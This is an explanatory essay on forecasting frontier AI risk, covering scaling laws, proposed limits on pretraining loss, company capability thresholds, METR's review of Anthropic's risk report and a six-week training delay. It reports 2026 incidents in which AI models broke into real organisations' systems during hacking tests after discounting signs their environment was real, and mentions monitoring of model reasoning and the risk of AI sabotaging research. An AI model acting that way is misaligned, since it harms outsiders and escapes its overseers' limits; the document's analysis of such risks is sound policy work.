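Defenders of such forecasts reply that officials have to judge the risk even if they never write down a number, since a government that declines to regulate DNA orders is acting as if the risk were low. Stating a number lets others see and dispute that assumption, whereas readers may take "unlikely" to mean anything from one in five to one in a million. A rough estimate may also be enough to make a decision. Suppose a screening law would cost $100 million a year and halve the risk, and the government is willing to spend $10 million to save a life. The law must then save an average of 10 lives a year, which it does if the yearly risk of an epidemic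 that kills 100,000 people is above 0.02%. Even if the median forecast of 0.3% were ten times too high, the law would still be worth passing.

That works only if people agree to within a factor of ten or so, and they didn't. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of the respondents put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more. The first group should reject the screening law, and the second should want much more than screening. The forecasts are good enough to justify a precaution with small downsides, but they are a weak basis for one with large downsides, such as stopping the release of a useful model. Narayanan and Kapoor are largely right about precautions of the second kind.

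### Pricing imagined disasters

All these forecasters answered questions that someone else had posed. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on disasters that nobody has listed. It divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. Analysts who rely on history tend to assume that the worst event so far is the worst possible, a mistake known as the Lucretius problem.

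Their model comes from insurance. Under a US terrorism insurance program, officials ask insurers what they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive material from a particular street corner in Atlanta, and they specify the time, the amount of explosive and the wind. No such attack has happened. Carpenter and colleagues propose doing the same for AI, repeatedly:

1. An agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, including the points at which someone could have prevented it.
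2. A separate group of underwriters, the people who price risks for insurers, estimates its yearly probability and the losses.
3. The agency combines these estimates with earlier ones and with any real events, publishes the result, and writes another story.

Keeping the two groups separate matters because people who have just worked out a disaster in detail may come to think it likely. SWAMI's researchers wrote equally detailed stories about data theft, but nobody then estimated how likely those were.

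In the simplest version, the expected yearly loss from each kind of event is its yearly frequency multiplied by its average cost. An analyst who uses only past losses will count a hypothetical $50 billion disaster as zero if it has never happened. If underwriters estimate its chance at 1 in 1,000 a year, it adds $50 million to the expected yearly loss. At 1 in 100,000, it adds only $500,000, so pricing a risk can also reassure people who have heard a frightening story about it.

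The Atlanta exercise is a precedent for only half of this, because the officials mainly wanted to know the losses. An insurer can estimate those from maps, property records and the behavior of radioactive dust. It has no comparable way to estimate how likely the attack is, and underwriters pricing an AI catastrophe would have to rely on personal judgment, as the institute's experts did. They would also have to decide how wide a range of events each scenario represents. The chance of a bomb going off on that exact corner in that exact wind is almost zero, far lower than the chance of some radioactive attack on some American city, and the price depends on which probability the underwriters use.

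## Frontier models that have not yet been trained

AI companies use years of measurements from their earlier models to judge the next frontier model before they train it. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The companies can forecast quite accurately how well a new model will predict text, but it is much harder to forecast what it will be able to do or whether it will do things nobody wanted.

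### What a scaling law predicts

Language model training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how these predictions are scored. Researchers give the model the first three words and check the probability it assigns to "chocolate". If the probability is 50%, the loss for this token is −ln(0.5), or 0.69. If it is 10%, the loss is 2.30. The average over many tokens is the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, and a lower loss means better predictions.

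In 2020 Jared Kaplan, a physicist working with OpenAI, and his colleagues found that loss falls smoothly as a model gets more computing power, data and parameters. The podcast CoRecursive reproduces their charts. A simple form of this scaling law is

L(C) = E + k / C^a,

where L is the loss and C is the computing power used in training. E is a floor, the part of the text that no model could predict. Researchers find E, k and a by fitting the curve to small training runs. Suppose runs with 1, 10 and 100 units of computing power give losses of 1.000, 0.897 and 0.815. The curve through these points has E = 0.5, k = 0.5 and a = 0.1, and it predicts a loss of 0.699 at 10,000 units. Each tenfold increase helps less than the one before. The first lowers the loss by 0.103 and the fourth by only 0.052.

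The method has worked on real models. OpenAI said in its GPT-4 technical report (2023) that it had accurately predicted the model's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. But such predictions rely on the training method staying the same, and some improvements show up only in large runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique whose effect would be badly understated by small runs alone, because it makes them 1.1 times as efficient but makes very large ones four times as efficient.

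### Why loss does not reveal abilities

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so an important ability can have almost no effect on it. Suppose one token in 1,000 depends on a difficult step in a proof, and a new model gives the correct token a 60% probability in those cases, up from 1% for the previous model. The average loss falls by about 0.004, and predicting punctuation slightly better could lower it by the same amount.

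Abilities can also appear suddenly while loss improves gradually. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 50-step task about 8% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the task about 61% of the time.

OpenAI could predict GPT-4's score on some programming problems, but other abilities were harder to predict. On a test of whether models judge a bet by its odds or its outcome, earlier models had done worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed this trend.

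In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the prediction losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that progress in prediction is the main source of new abilities. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. The middle column below converts each loss into a typical probability (the geometric mean) for the correct token.

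| Loss | Typical probability | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | A model that began to produce major results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | "Further transformative capabilities" |

Nobody could have worked out the last column from the first two. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki admitting that he doesn't know what the next abilities will be, and that today's tests may not cover them.

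Loss also doesn't measure anything a model learns after pretraining, when companies use reinforcement learning that can greatly increase its abilities. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, that loss also differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress over those years therefore didn't show up in loss.

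### A sudden change in the trend

Two days later, METR analyzed Pachocki's data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), which fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

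If methods stay fixed and computing power grows steadily, a scaling law predicts a gradual slowdown, so something else must have changed. AI may have helped OpenAI's researchers find better methods. A commenter on the forum LessWrong proposes a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026). OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of human ideas and used computing power it already had. The fast rate would then end when the backlog ran out.

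The timing fits that explanation, but it doesn't rule out help from AI. The philosopher Toby Ord worried instead that the curve's shape might come from the way OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. Choosing between these explanations would be easier if OpenAI published the computing power behind each model. Until then, the new rate is a weak basis for predicting the loss of a model planned for late 2027.

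### Limits based on loss

Pachocki wants companies to agree on a loss that none of them will go below until they can understand and monitor AI better. One milestone would be a successor to monitors that read a model's written reasoning. The limit would apply to models nobody has trained yet, and companies could use small training runs to forecast whether a planned model would cross it.

Davidmanheim points out that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one company's model treats "chocolate" as a single token and gives it a probability of 25%, for a loss of 1.39. Another company's model splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 50%. The whole word still gets 25%, but the loss per token is 0.69, so this model would reach the limit sooner without predicting any better. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this difference, but the companies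 would still need to use the same test text and keep it out of training.

Companies would also have a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much that would matter, using models that anyone can download. Among models with the same loss, capability scores rose about half as fast (plausibly 35% to 75%) as at the frontier of downloadable models. If this carries over to the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that it does, and companies subject to a limit would probably work harder on everything it didn't cover.

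In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) add that companies could cheat, for example by building a very capable model that never used the letter Z and so scored terribly on ordinary text. They still think the limit would be better than nothing.

Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied by publishing his own company's curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but thinks a limit based on loss would need other measures alongside it. That seems right. Loss is the easiest thing to predict about the next model, but it is too far removed from the harms to be the only basis for a rule.

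### Thresholds and safety margins

Company safety policies start from the harms they aim to prevent. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. One example is the ability to help a person with basic training make a biological weapon. A company can choose the threshold before anyone knows which model will reach it.

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, included a numerical safety margin. The company would test a model after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better methods. It would design the tests to give a warning while the dangerous ability was still about a sixfold increase away. A model that narrowly passed one test would therefore be tested again before it could become dangerous. If Anthropic could not add adequate safeguards in time, it would pause, as GovAI's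 *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts.

These commitments became looser. A later version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed lighter safeguards if a model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. In February 2026 the company dropped its pledge to pause. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead." Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations unilaterally. It also says it cannot yet specify which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold.

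OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before release for models rated "High", and during development as well for those rated "Critical". The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "alert thresholds" below its danger levels, to warn that a model may reach a danger level before the next round of tests. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for hacking but not the danger level.

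All three companies have a threshold for AI that automates AI research, the ability OpenAI plans to build by March 2028.

| Policy | Threshold | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | AI could replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress | Planned safeguards, and outside review of any heavily redacted risk report |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A superhuman AI researcher, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | No further development until OpenAI has set standards for safeguards |
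| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a competitive cost | Stronger security, and a documented safety argument before wide use inside the company |

OpenAI's required response is the strictest, but its threshold is much higher than Anthropic's. If AI made a company's progress three times as fast, the company would be past Anthropic's threshold but still well short of OpenAI's.

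The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign must divide each major risk into tiers, defined at least partly by capabilities, and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have already reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions. They must also leave a safety margin for weaknesses in their tests and for abilities that a model might gain after testing.

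The forecast matters because some safeguards take longer to build than the time a warning leaves. If a company needs a year to secure its models against foreign intelligence agencies, and its tests give five months' notice, it has to start seven months before the warning. But companies can generally follow the code by publishing no more than summaries of their policies, so outsiders may never be able to grade the forecasts as they graded "AI 2027".

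### One threshold from forecast to safeguard

Under Anthropic's threshold for automated research, progress counts as doubled when one year brings as much as two years would have brought before. If effective compute used to grow ninefold a year, it would have to grow 81-fold a year to meet this definition. A sixfold safety margin in effective compute would then last about five months instead of ten.

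The pace must be double both what Anthropic would have expected and the fastest pace it had sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that AI caused much of the change.

At the start of November 2026, Anthropic forecast in a document for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. The same week, METR published its finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, and Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, concluded that the company had already met the threshold.

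A pseudonymous critic disputes the cause in a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024. The critic notes that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason. AI agents were then too weak to explain the change. Anthropic's progress sped up in late 2025, perhaps because it adopted the same technique later. This is a good reason to doubt that AI is the main cause, though METR had access to internal evidence that the critic did not. It is a weaker objection to the threshold itself, because Anthropic requires only that a large contribution from AI be plausible.

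For this threshold, Anthropic plans research into much stronger security, logs of all critical AI development, which other AIs will search for signs of trouble, and regular studies of its models' behavior. It also planned to build an automated system that was better at getting around its safeguards than the outside testers it pays. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished this system on October 6, almost three months early. But the system tests safeguards against people who want help with chemical or biological weapons, so it does little about an AI that sabotages the research it is automating.

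Anthropic recommends that all companies in the industry show, at this threshold, that neither foreign states nor their own chief executives could misuse the models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models themselves are unlikely to cause one. Anthropic hasn't promised to meet this stricter standard on its own, so it can cross the threshold and continue development without meeting it.

### METR's review and the 2026 incidents

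The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) judged that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions. METR reviewed that part of the report in October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the company's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

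A safety argument that relies on a model's limited abilities can be sound for one model and useless for the next. Anthropic expects its first safety arguments to be of this kind and to need stronger evidence later. Its risk report also lists the possibility that abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". Scaling laws predict loss, so they give little help in predicting when the argument will fail.

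The year's accidents were a partial test of the policies. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models broke into real organizations' systems during hacking tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but someone had set up the tests incorrectly and left them connected to the internet. In "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 targeted a real software project, though the institute reported no harm.

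The companies had foreseen some of this. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had thresholds for hacking, and Anthropic's August report listed sealed-off test environments among its safeguards. But in their policies, the companies focused mostly on people misusing a model or a model sabotaging its developer, and paid less attention to the danger that safety tests could pose to outsiders. None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's July policy specifically covers hacking. Two are for chemical and biological weapons, one is for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one is for automated research.

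The policies aim to prevent catastrophes, and none of these incidents was one, so it would be unfair to call this a complete failure. But the incidents show that a model can cause harm without passing a catastrophic threshold when modest errors by people and software combine. An assessor could have anticipated that by asking, before training, where the next model would run and what it could access from there.

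### A six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the risk depends on how companies build AI, and that they now need to "slow down enough to navigate it safely". Amodei still opposes a pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

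Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop the next. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading that day, so investors evidently did not see the plan as a serious setback.

The AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Such a small effect is plausible because Anthropic's researchers can keep running smaller experiments during the delay. The January run will therefore start with better methods than a November run would have had, which makes up for much of the lost time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes Amodei's essay but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and an agreement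 with China.

The waiting rule has a larger effect because it applies to every new model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. Researchers would keep using the previous model while they waited, and it would be only slightly worse. Amodei had earlier written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but neither rule would delay superintelligence that long.

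These estimates depend on a model whose forecasters had been surprised by METR's findings only weeks before. They also leave out how Anthropic's staff use the days they count. Six weeks would be useful if the company fixed the monitoring weaknesses METR described, even if dangerous abilities arrived almost on schedule. Anthropic could show it had done so by publishing what it fixed before the January run.

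### Acting before the evidence is in

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI advances quickly, while evidence about its risks arrives slowly and is hard to interpret. Governments that act early may commit themselves to measures that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm.

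This is close to Collingridge's dilemma. Collingridge worried that a technology would become entrenched, and Bengio's group also worries that a bad rule would. A limit on loss could become entrenched if companies reorganized their research around it and regulators kept enforcing it after it stopped tracking danger. Capability thresholds are an attempt to escape the dilemma by letting a government decide now what to do if a certain ability appears. They work only if the test detects the ability and the safeguard is ready when it appears.

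*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists what is still missing at each stage of the process, from planning to reducing the risk. It distinguishes gaps in the science from conflicts with established safety practice and from failures to apply existing methods. Each calls for a different remedy, since more research won't help if a company ignores a standard that everyone accepts.

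Several of the problems are especially hard before training. Safety engineers normally begin by describing what a product is for, where people will use it and how they might misuse it. A general-purpose model has no single use, and its abilities depend on the tools and software that others later connect to it. Ziosi and colleagues find that methods for anticipating misuse are immature and that most organizations don't list possible misuses systematically. A company could start such a list before training and add to it as it learns more from small training runs and early versions.

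They also find unsolved problems in estimating how likely and severe a harm would be, and in deciding how much risk to accept. Better forecasts would improve the estimates but cannot settle how much risk is acceptable, since most of the people who would bear the risk have no say in the company's decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the safety policy normally decide. The board and an independent trust must also approve if the company's case relies heavily on the argument that its competitors' models are dangerous anyway.
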